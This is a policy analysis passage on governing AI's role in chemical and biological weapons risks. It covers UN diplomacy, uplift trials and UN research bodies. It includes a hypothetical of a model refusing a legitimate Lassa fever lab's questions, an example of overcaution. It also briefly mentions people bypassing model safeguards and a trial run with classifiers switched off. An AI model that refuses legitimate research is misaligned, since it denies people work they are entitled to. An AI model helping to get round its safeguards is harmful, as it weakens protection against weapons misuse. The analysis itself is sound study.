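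American diplomats applied the same policy to military AI. In late 2025 they voted against a First Committee resolution on the subject. In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, they said they feared that the resolution would start the UN on a path towards central control of AI and of American "warfighters", and that letting the UN decide the future of AI would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". They added that the US military had been the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons, and that they would gladly discuss the subject outside the UN.

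In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive", though it expected AI itself to increase confidence in arms control agreements. It was also impatient with UN diplomacy on nuclear weapons, and said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the nuclear resolutions that the obstacle to disarmament is the conduct of China and Russia, "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

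This position is fairly new. In March 2024 the United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which had 123 co-sponsors, including China (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*). Later that year it voted for an earlier version of the military resolution (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States reversed its position after a change of president, so another president could change it back.

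The US position has shifted somewhat since 2025, mostly in domestic policy. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* took Kratsios's Security Council speech as a sign of scepticism even about voluntary compacts, yet five months later the United States signed the non-binding New Delhi declaration. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of regulation. Washington now seems willing to control frontier AI quite firmly, as long as it does so itself. Its stated objection to the Russian draft on civilian AI in November 2026 was narrower than its objections of 2025. American distrust of the General Assembly also extends beyond AI. EconoTimes reported that, in the same committee, the United States argued that trade discussions belonged in bodies such as the World Trade Organization rather than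 the Assembly.

One reply is that the UN has proposed very little control to reject. Klare explains that the military resolution authorised only a three-day exchange of views among governments and a written summary. In September 2025, Spain's prime minister answered the Americans by defending the UN as the legitimate and inclusive place for such talks, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

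The objection to this view is stronger for weapons, because American controls on American companies do not cover a Chinese model that someone downloads in a third country, and an epidemic that started there could reach the United States. At the meeting where Kratsios spoke, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, warned of "ultra novel chemical and biological weapons" within reach of malign actors. Axios (2025) noted that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on how to handle an AI disaster. The national approach is also incomplete at home, because the government's new pre-release tests cover only hacking, as far as anyone has announced.

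None of this shows that the UN is the right place to fill the gap. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the developers that matter, and the two governments could negotiate it without the other 191 UN members. American worries about where UN talks might lead also have some basis, since the Secretary-General's advisers left open the possibility of an enforcement agency.

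### The fear that safety will become a barrier

Kratsios also said in New Delhi that a focus on safety "isolates developing countries" from the AI economy. Several developing countries have complained of exclusion too, but they mostly blame the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies, many of them American.

At the Security Council meeting in September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said AI must not become "a tool of coercion or technological monopoly". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for an end to "artificially imposed technological barriers" and to the overstretching of national security. China is the main target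 of American controls on chip exports, so it has its own reasons for opposing such barriers.

These speakers were discussing AI in general. The link to weapons safeguards comes from an older dispute in the BWC. Article X gives members a right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology, and bars governments from applying the treaty in ways that hold back other members' development. Sharma (2025) analysed developing countries' statements in the BWC's working group and found that Article X was one of their two main points of contention. The Non-Aligned countries argued that COVID-19 had shown how poorly members carry out Article X. They have long suspected that export controls on laboratory equipment protect rich countries' industries as well as their security.

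An AI filter could easily revive that suspicion. Suppose a laboratory in Freetown studies Lassa fever, a viral disease that kills people in Sierra Leone every year. A model refuses to answer its questions because they resemble questions a weapon-maker would ask. The developer exempts vetted users, but it has never heard of the laboratory, and nobody it trusts can vouch for the staff. The model answers the same questions when a university in Boston asks them. For the laboratory in Freetown, the effect might be almost the same as an export control, though no government has passed one, and the laboratory has nowhere to appeal.

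Supporters of common safeguards reply that the safeguards can be designed to provide access. In UNIDIR's *Panellists Recommendations* (2026), one expert proposed harmonising filters, tiers of access and developers' responsibilities, while including training and equity so that the global South can use the safeguarded tools. Another, Sana Zakaria, wanted the BWC's proposed science mechanism to share its findings promptly so that countries could ask for help closing their own security gaps. Most of the governments that complain about access also want protection. Attaf asked for rules to keep new kinds of weapons away from non-state armed groups, and Ma wanted a joint international response to terrorists' misuse of AI. India has proposed a framework for carrying out the BWC nationally that includes identifying high-risk agents, according to ANI.

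These proposals leave open who would vet the laboratory in Freetown and who would pay. They also leave the harder problem of unequal access. Mozambique and Iran, both among Sharma's examples of countries that spoke on these issues, have the same rights under Article X. A developer or its home government might open a biology model to researchers in one and refuse those in the other, which is the kind of discrimination that the Non-Aligned countries object to. If access depends on trust between governments, some peaceful scientists will lose it because of where they live.

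The American export programme is another answer to the same complaint, but it would not satisfy many of those complaining. Kratsios promised buyers of American data centres, "They build it; it's yours." But Somalia's president warned against technological dependency, and a country that runs its hospitals on American models has to worry that Washington could have them withdrawn, as it did with Anthropic's. Sierra Leone and Pakistan want the UN to have a leading role, and China has offered developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. The United States said in a statement on cybersecurity that the UN had "no operational role in capacity building" beyond helping with voluntary arrangements. Both sides oppose barriers to AI, but they disagree about whether the UN or the market should remove them.

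### Distraction and deadlock

In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian troops' use of tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine had become "standard practice and commonplace", according to IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute. Chloropicrin is a choking agent that armies used in the First World War. The Kremlin has called such accusations baseless. If the agencies are right, Russia is repeatedly violating the CWC, of which it is a member, with an old chemical and without the help of AI.

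Much of what worries disarmament specialists is of this kind. The BWC still has no means of verification after half a century, as Lentzos reminded the First Committee, and the OPCW can't pay for the inspections it already has to carry out. Given this record, a specialist can reasonably ask why scarce money and meeting time should go to what a chatbot might one day help a terrorist do.

New subjects can also attract money that old ones don't, because governments would rather announce a contribution to something new than one towards inspectors' salaries. The United States helped to pay for the OPCW's working group on AI, and a year later it was behind with its regular dues. A country with one or two diplomats in Geneva or The Hague has a similar problem with time, because work on AI leaves them less time for everything else.

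There is little sign so far that AI has crowded out the older work. The money spent on the OPCW's group may never have been available for its regular budget. BWC delegates have spent hardly any of their formal sessions on AI, so AI can't explain their slow progress. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the First Committee closely, describes AI as making an already dire situation worse, which is a reason to work on both AI and the older problems.

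Some measures would help with both. NTI recommends a stronger support unit for the BWC, a regular review of new science, and assessments of how well each country carries out the treaty, modelled on those health officials already use for epidemics. A better-staffed unit could follow AI and chase up members that never submit their annual reports. But these measures need money from governments that are not paying for what they have already agreed to.

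Deadlock is the more serious danger. If the BWC's members added rules on AI to their existing disputes, they would bring in the American objection to global governance and the developing countries' complaint about access, and any one member could block the result. A government with no strong opinion on AI could still hold up a paragraph on it to win concessions on export controls. Even the Security Council, with only fifteen members, worded a recent statement on AI cautiously, which the Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes to divisions over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Deadlock could also delay AI policy if developers or national regulators waited for a treaty body to agree on standards before setting their own.

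The OPCW's working group on AI reached consensus partly because its experts kept to science and left the political decisions to others. The BWC's proposed science mechanism could avoid governments' disagreements in the same way. But governments would eventually have to decide whether to require companies to report suspicious queries, and the same disagreements would then return.

Those who want to fix the older problems first would also get only partial support from the United States. Its delegation told the First Committee in 2025 that persistent violations of arms control agreements were "unacceptable". That autumn, however, it postponed its own regular resolution on compliance and, citing the cost, voted against creating an expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament. Sharma found that the other main point of contention for developing countries was the BWC's annual reports, which many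 specialists regard as a bare minimum.

In the BWC, all these disputes now affect the same package. Pakistan has proposed its own mechanism for cooperation and assistance under Article X, and discusses it together with the science mechanism. The United States has raised difficulties over funding. The one part of the draft that would give members regular advice on AI could therefore fail because of a dispute over who pays for laboratories and training, even if nobody objects to its AI provisions.

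## How strong is the evidence that AI helps with chemical and biological weapons?

The case for linking AI institutions with the weapons treaties depends partly on how much AI helps attackers. If current models helped an attacker far more than a search engine does, governments would urgently need a way to pass on warnings, but if they helped only slightly more, the money might be better spent on chemical inspectors. In several studies since 2025, researchers have found strong evidence that AI helps with written and computer-based tasks, weak evidence that it helps in the laboratory, and very little evidence about chemical weapons.

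### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio leads the shared scientific assessment of advanced AI that governments requested at the Bletchley summit. The first edition, published in January 2025, covered a wider range of subjects than the second, including bias, privacy and copyright. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on risks from the most capable models. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of countries includes China, India and Britain, but not the United States or Russia. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that commented on drafts. The writers had the final say over the text, and they make no specific policy recommendations.

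The chapter on biological and chemical risks describes the strength of the evidence in words, without a formal grading scale, and lists the gaps. It expresses fairly high confidence about what models know. On many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, models now match or beat experts, and OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at working out why virology procedures had gone wrong. The chapter expresses much less confidence about what this means in practice, and calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed".

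The chapter's most quoted finding is that developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, also without "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning under the company's own framework. These decisions are evidence that the old tests could no longer provide reassurance, but not that any of the models would have enabled a novice to make a working weapon.

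Bengio and colleagues also report two changes in the science since January 2025. AI agents can now search the literature, design an experiment and operate laboratory equipment in sequence. New studies suggest that models give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though Bengio and colleagues want larger studies to confirm this. The only study they cite as showing substantial help in a practical setting was Anthropic's test of its own model.

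Specialised biological software is a separate worry because company filters on chatbots don't cover it. One survey cited in the chapter found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another, researchers judged that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open source.

The chapter mentions the BWC and the CWC only as a difficulty for researchers. Scientists who test how much AI helps people make a real weapon, or who publish the results, might unintentionally break one of the treaties or a national security law. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. The chapter does not mention the OPCW, and it describes no role for the treaty bodies in the defences it discusses, which include filters, screening DNA orders and watching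 for outbreaks.

### A laboratory trial and a computer trial

Later in February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, an American non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and nearly all with very little experience of laboratory biology. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff taught participants safety rules but no techniques, and the people who assessed the samples did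 not know which group had made them.

The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the later tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them.

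The researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one. Its designers expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, and the researchers calculate that this left only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was still a big improvement on earlier laboratory trials, which had ten participants at most.

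*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study from the same month, found a much larger effect. In it, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. The study again compared using AI with using the internet alone. Ten of the novices came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written questions, switching between working with AI and working without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and did programming tasks either with AI or without it.

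In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, a bit more than threefold. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which makes the effect sound a little larger. The difference is still big, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On a long virology problem, however, the AI group did no better than the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, a good part of the help novices get from models is in finding the right material.

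Nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The researchers take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly work. But participants were answering questions from biology tests, many of which a student might ask, so the result is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle an explicit request for a weapon.

Estimates of the added risk also depend on what a new model is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a study in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with help from either the developer's new model, Beam, or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work, and the group was too small for a statistically significant result. Comparing Beam with a model that people can already use is a sensible way to decide whether releasing it adds to the danger. But if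 every developer compares its model only with the previous one, the help available to a novice could grow enormously over a few years without any single release looking risky.

### Why the tests disagree

Knowledge tests, computer tasks and laboratory trials measure different things, and a model's good results in one may not carry over to the next. In a knowledge test, experts write the questions in precise technical language and the model answers alone. In a computer task, a person has to ask the questions and recognise a good answer. In a laboratory trial, that person also has to do the physical work the answer describes.

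Zhang and colleagues also tested models without a human user, which showed how much was lost at the second stage. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent. Novices may not know which follow-up question to ask, or may reject a correct answer because it looks odd. In Active Site's trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

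The usual explanation for failure in the laboratory is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If this is the main barrier, a better chatbot will do little to lower it. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by RAND and SecureBio, an American biosecurity group, weakens this explanation. In it, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined Active Site's records, going through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

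They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the correct ones, but many asked for several things and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method by their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Much of the failure therefore came at a stage that needs no manual skill and where the models often gave bad advice.

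Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the other participants would have succeeded with better advice. The 29 may also have been more careful and would have done well in the lab anyway. Even so, the trial's result now seems to reflect the abilities of mid-2025 models more than a lasting human limitation.

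Large trials go out of date quickly. One of the Active Site trial's authors wrote for METR (2026) that the study took a team of four over a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Developers usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading set of biology questions, so what is lacking is mainly people who can run one. The author suggests running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quick tests that companies apply to each model. He accepts that this works only where a company can tighten its safeguards later, so it would do little good for a model whose weights anyone can download.

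The trials also leave out trained biologists, who may have the most to gain because they can spot wrong answers and need help with fewer steps. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September in which scientists, not novices, had used Claude for worrying biological research. Five cases can't show how common such use is or how much the model contributed. But METR argues that researchers should start piloting studies of expert teams now, because such teams are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

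British official assessments this autumn are similarly divided. In October the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. The AI Security Institute had found that models were improving at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*.

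### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

Hardly any of this evidence concerns chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators have paid less attention to chemistry, and many developers in effect use biology tests to assess both risks. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a 2026 post in a newsletter about chemical, biological and nuclear threats, explains that biology got more attention because a pathogen can reproduce and spread, so the worst biological attack could kill far more people than the worst chemical one. OpenAI put the two kinds of weapon in one category and used biology tests to decide whether a model had reached its higher thresholds.

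Developers have limited time and few specialists, so it is reasonable to start with the worst case. The METR post adds that scores on many tests in different subjects tend to rise together, so a model that is good at biology is likely to be good at chemistry too.

A high score on biology tests may therefore be a fair warning about a model's abilities in chemistry, but a low score is much weaker reassurance. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, point out that making and using sarin, a nerve agent, involves entirely different steps from making a virus. A model could be weak at the biological steps and strong at the chemical ones, and a combined threshold that relied on biology tests would miss it. The laboratory evidence applies even less well to chemistry, because novices' success or failure at keeping human cells alive for several weeks is almost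 no indication of whether they could handle a toxic chemical without poisoning themselves.

A developer can also make claims about chemical weapons that its tests barely support. In the chapter on chemical and biological evaluation in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta says it focused on biological agents. But one of the two catastrophic outcomes it checked for includes the spread of chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. Meta concluded that releasing the model openly was unlikely to increase the risk of either outcome. That may well be true, but the conclusion about chemical weapons depends largely on biological testing.

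Like Sofi, Hersman and Nelson object to the focus on pandemics, and they add that developers pay too little attention to governments and organised groups. They argue that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. They give no example, so the pattern is not established, but the possibility is a reason for companies to check their records. They argue more convincingly that neither companies nor governments can design a realistic chemical test alone, because companies know what users ask and governments hold secret intelligence on what attackers have tried.

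Evaluators have done some work on chemistry since the complaints began. *Mind the Chemical Gap* lists several sets of chemical questions, one of them with more than 30,000 prompts about the properties of chemicals, the law and requests for synthesis. All of them test whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or will refuse to discuss it. None tests whether a model could help an analyst spot a secret weapons programme in trade records and satellite pictures, which is the use that would interest the OPCW most. (The post also presents the OPCW's 2026 report as a criticism of the use of biology as a stand-in, but the commentary it cites for this dates from November 2025, four months before the OPCW published.)

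*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to test whether models help non-experts plan misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what public tools already allow. Signature Science (2026), an American contractor, says it designs laboratory tests of both chemical and biological uplift. The work seems to have started, but there appears to be no published chemical trial close to the scale of Active Site's. Such a trial should be legal, since volunteers could make a harmless medicine that requires some of the same skills as making a chemical weapon.

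### What would change people's minds

Sceptics can point out that about 94 per cent of the novices in the Active Site trial failed, even with a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. Those who are alarmed can reply that five people with almost no training and no AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that it is unwise to count on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make a similar case using the example of a Norwegian extremist who taught himself enough difficult chemistry to build a bomb. This uses chemistry as evidence about biology, and is open to the same objection as the more usual practice of using biology as evidence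 about chemistry.

A Forecasting Research Institute survey gives a better idea of which results would matter. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the Active Site trial. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

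The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent before they saw the trial's surprising results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The institute then asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7 per cent. So a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double their estimate, presumably because an attacker faces many other obstacles. The forecasters expected a lower success rate with AI, with a median prediction of 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

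A success rate of 25 per cent would probably persuade many sceptics, though not all, that models had become a practical help to novices. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts see getting equipment and controlled materials as major barriers, and Active Site removed both. The remaining sceptics would want to see novices plan the whole project, including where to work and what to buy. Researchers could test this with a harmless product.

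To be reassured, people who are alarmed would reasonably want larger trials that use current models and participants with real practice in using them, as well as separate trials with trained scientists. A repeat with 153 people and similar success rates could miss a moderate effect again. If larger, better-designed trials kept finding little difference, it would be hard to keep treating high scores on knowledge tests as a sign of imminent danger.

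Governments can't sensibly wait for all of these trials before acting. The METR post argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, since good filters take months to develop. The same reasoning favours setting up a cheap way for AI institutes to warn treaty bodies now, and waiting for stronger evidence before giving those bodies expensive new duties. For chemical weapons, the most useful next step is a trial, because neither side has a laboratory result yet.

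## Do UN research bodies see the same risk?

Nearly all the evidence on how much AI helps weapon-makers comes from AI developers, government institutes and researchers who work with them. Governments that distrust these sources might prefer to hear from the United Nations, which has its own research staff. UNIDIR studies disarmament, UNICRI studies crime and terrorism, and the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) supports treaty meetings and prepares the Secretary-General's reports on weapons. People at all three take the danger seriously, but they mostly rely on tests of AI models run by others, and they tend to treat AI as one of several technologies that strain the treaties.

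### How UNIDIR judged chatbots

UNIDIR's main study of chatbots is *Large Language Models and International Security* (Puscas, 2024), a primer for diplomats. Puscas reviewed published research and interviewed three experts. On biological weapons, she relied mainly on four tests, which had mixed results. In one, people bypassed models' safeguards and obtained harmful information. Anthropic found that its model sometimes had expert-level knowledge and that larger models tended to have more of it. OpenAI measured only slight gains over ordinary internet use, and they were not statistically significant. RAND found that chatbots did not make plans for a biological attack any more workable, though it did not study whether anyone could carry the plans out.

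Puscas concluded that models were of limited use for producing biological weapons, and warned that this might not last. That was a fair reading in November 2024, but all four tests date from between June 2023 and January 2024, so a diplomat who relies on the primer today is using results about three years old. OpenAI's o3, which beat most specialists at virology troubleshooting, came out the year after the primer.

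Her forecasts have held up better than her conclusion. She expected models to be useful to people who already had some training, such as a molecular biologist who needed to learn virology quickly. METR now wants researchers to study this group. She also expected models to give better help with failed experiments once they could interpret pictures, which current models can do.

Puscas recommended that governments, academics and companies talk to each other more, that researchers do more work on AI safety and security, and that diplomats discuss language models in existing talks, including those on biological weapons. UNIDIR has done a good deal on its own to advance the last of these.

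UNIDIR is also treating AI as a proliferation problem, much as arms controllers treat missiles or centrifuges. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) sets out to map how non-state groups could get hold of AI and adapt it. It uses two case studies, one on autonomous weapons such as converted commercial drones and the other on malicious uses of open language models. In a second phase, planned for 2026, UNIDIR would assess whether export controls and other arms-control measures could help.

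The idea of AI "proliferating" fits open models better than it does a company's chatbot, because an attacker needs only an account to use a chatbot, and export controls don't stop a user who already has authorized access.

### Briefings for members of the biological convention

UNIDIR does most of its work on AI and biology through its Science and Technology Watchtower, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a project to identify new technologies and analyse their risks and opportunities for disarmament. The European Union has funded at least part of the project. Since November 2025, UNIDIR and the BWC's support unit, part of UNODA, have held briefings for the convention's members through the project.

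UNIDIR's November session, *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025), was about biological design tools, specialised software for designing proteins and other molecules. The speakers included the founder of SynBio Africa and biosecurity researchers from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

The February session, UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), came closer to the companies' concerns. One speaker worked in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, which receives developers' confidential reports on their new models. Another came from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. During the 90-minute session, diplomats who deal with biological weapons could question an official who regulates frontier models. She could hardly have told them what was in a confidential report, but the session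 shows that the two sets of institutions can start to build a link through an online meeting, without a new mandate.

UNIDIR has also examined the hacking of biological laboratories and their data, a risk that chatbot evaluators rarely mention. In *Cyberbiosecurity*, Mazeaud and Kastelic (2025) suggest that specialists should first agree on what cyberbiosecurity covers, and that BWC members could then discuss it in their working group along with other scientific developments.

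UNIDIR and the support unit held two more meetings in August 2026, during the working group's session in Geneva, and UNIDIR (2026) reported on them the following month. At the first, members of existing scientific advisory bodies offered advice on the science mechanism that BWC members were negotiating. Some said that a committee that can't agree should record the dissenting views openly in its report, because this is often more useful than a forced consensus. That could matter for AI, since specialists disagree about what the laboratory trials mean. Participants with experience of the Secretary-General's scientific board added that advice has an effect only once someone has translated it for diplomats.

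At the second meeting, researchers presented tools that governments could use without waiting for a verification system. VERTIC, a British organisation that works on treaty verification, and King's College London used a method borrowed from nuclear inspectors to map the possible routes from obtaining a biological agent to having a weapon. They listed the signs that each stage might leave and checked which monitoring measures would detect them. The BWC's annual reports would miss some of these signs. A team in Hamburg is training an AI model to detect when a factory has replaced its declared bacteria with a different strain. If it works, inspectors could check a plant without learning the confidential details of its process.

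Two weeks before the working group's December session, UNIDIR published Khotcholava's article, which treats AI as one of several biological threats. The article's scope is broad partly because the BWC covers agents that attack animals and crops as well as people. That scope also exposes a possible gap in the companies' policies, since a threshold based on mass casualties might not cover a model that could help someone destroy a country's wheat.

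### Research on terrorism

UNICRI worries about terrorists and criminals, who are also the main concern of most developers. Itworked with the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre to produce *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a study of how terrorists might misuse AI. Koithara's *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* reports that the study's subjects include cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, faked videos and terrorist financing, and that its researchers knew of no confirmed case of terrorists using AI in an attack.

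Koithara dates the study to May 2025, but UNICRI lists it among items from mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. If UNICRI's date is right, we can infer very little about the present from the absence of confirmed cases. In June 2021 the same two bodies also launched a report on how advances in science and technology affect efforts to stop terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction.

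UNICRI has kept working on these weapons since then. It publishes *1540 Compass*, a journal about carrying out the Security Council resolution on non-state groups, and devoted the January 2026 issue to proliferation through finance and trade. It also has a centre for AI and robotics and has studied the security risks of synthetic biology. On paper, no other UN body combines terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and AI so neatly. But its best-known studies of the combination predate the models that now cause concern, and updating them would be an obvious project for a donor to fund.

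Nuclear terrorism gets less attention in this work than biology. Channel Africa's *UN warns rising technology use increases risk of nuclear terrorism* reports that UN experts have warned that drones and AI could make nuclear or radiological attacks more feasible. The dangers they list include "dirty bombs", attacks on nuclear plants and the theft of a complete weapon. Physics information from a chatbot would be of limited help with most of these, because the attacker's main problem is obtaining the material or getting into the building.

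### Conferences and industry talks

UNIDIR has experts on both AI and biological weapons, but they work in separate programmes. The Security and Technology Programme deals with AI, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme deals with the treaties. The two do work together, as they did on the study of laboratory hacking, but much of the AI programme's work is on military uses. UNIDIR (2026) says that its research on AI and autonomy informs the talks on autonomous weapons and wider discussions of military AI.

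Its annual conference has the same emphasis. The agenda of UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026), held in Geneva in June, covers bias in algorithms, attacks on satellite analysis, deepfakes of prisoners of war and mental health care for veterans. No session title mentions biological or chemical weapons. The closest was a panel of just under an hour on AI and "other disarmament fields", whose speakers included people from Hitachi, Cisco and AI Safety Asia. Weapons of mass destruction may well have come up there or in an on-stage interview with the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they were a side issue.

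At the first of these conferences, in 2025, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, Gosia Loy, said it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve technology companies from the outset in frameworks for safe AI, as UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025) reported. UNIDIR had already launched a roundtable with Microsoft in March 2024 for companies, researchers and officials. The roundtable's 26 publicly listed members, according to UNIDIR's *RAISE*, include people from Microsoft, Hitachi, the Russian foreign ministry's academy, Tsinghua University in Beijing and institutes in India and Pakistan.

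Few groups that discuss AI safety have members from all those countries. But nobody on the list works for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though some members have asked not to be named. The group's six themes, which include trust-building and data practices, are all about responsible military use.

UNIDIR is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies with the UN human rights office, and these too cover AI in the military domain. They would not normally apply to a civilian chatbot that a terrorist consults. The UN's scientific panel on AI covers only non-military AI. UNIDIR could in principle cover both, but for now its work with industry concerns military AI and its biological briefings concern civilian AI.

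### How the two sides differ

Developers mostly test whether a chatbot would help a lone individual or a small group, because those are the users they can detect and block. UN researchers study such people too, but they pay more attention to governments, which are bound by the treaties and ran the worst past programmes. This focus usefully offsets the companies' neglect of states, and the mapping by VERTIC and King's College London could apply as easily to a state laboratory as to a private one.

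The two sides also focus on somewhat different tools. In the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), a survey for the General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres discussed biological design tools before chatbots. He warned that design tools might let someone develop an agent that evades export controls, and that language models might help people find materials and information. Companies concentrate on chatbots because that is what they sell, while independent scientists cover both. At UNIDIR's August meeting, RAND presented a scale for grading the risk of biological AI tools. Bengio and colleagues cite ratings of such tools that appear to be based on RAND's research on that scale, so diplomats and AI scientists are already hearing from the same small group of specialists on this subject.

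They differ more over evidence. UN researchers rely on published studies, interviews and meetings. UNIDIR (2024), for instance, held a closed-door workshop for a paper on how countries could build confidence in one another's use of AI. Such meetings are good for finding out what governments would accept, but they can't establish how much a model helps a novice. UN researchers do cite people who have measured this, but with a delay. In July 2025, two years after Anthropic published its first results, Guterres wrote that companies had "started conducting preliminary assessments" of the risks.

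AI testers may not know which tasks most attackers fail at. Maps of the routes to a weapon could help them choose which tasks to test.

Developers favour thresholds and filters as remedies, while the UN bodies prefer training, dialogue and voluntary standards. UNIDIR, for example, runs a five-month course on the BWC and a fellowship that teaches women diplomats about AI. Puscas does not recommend a threshold above which a model would be too dangerous to release.

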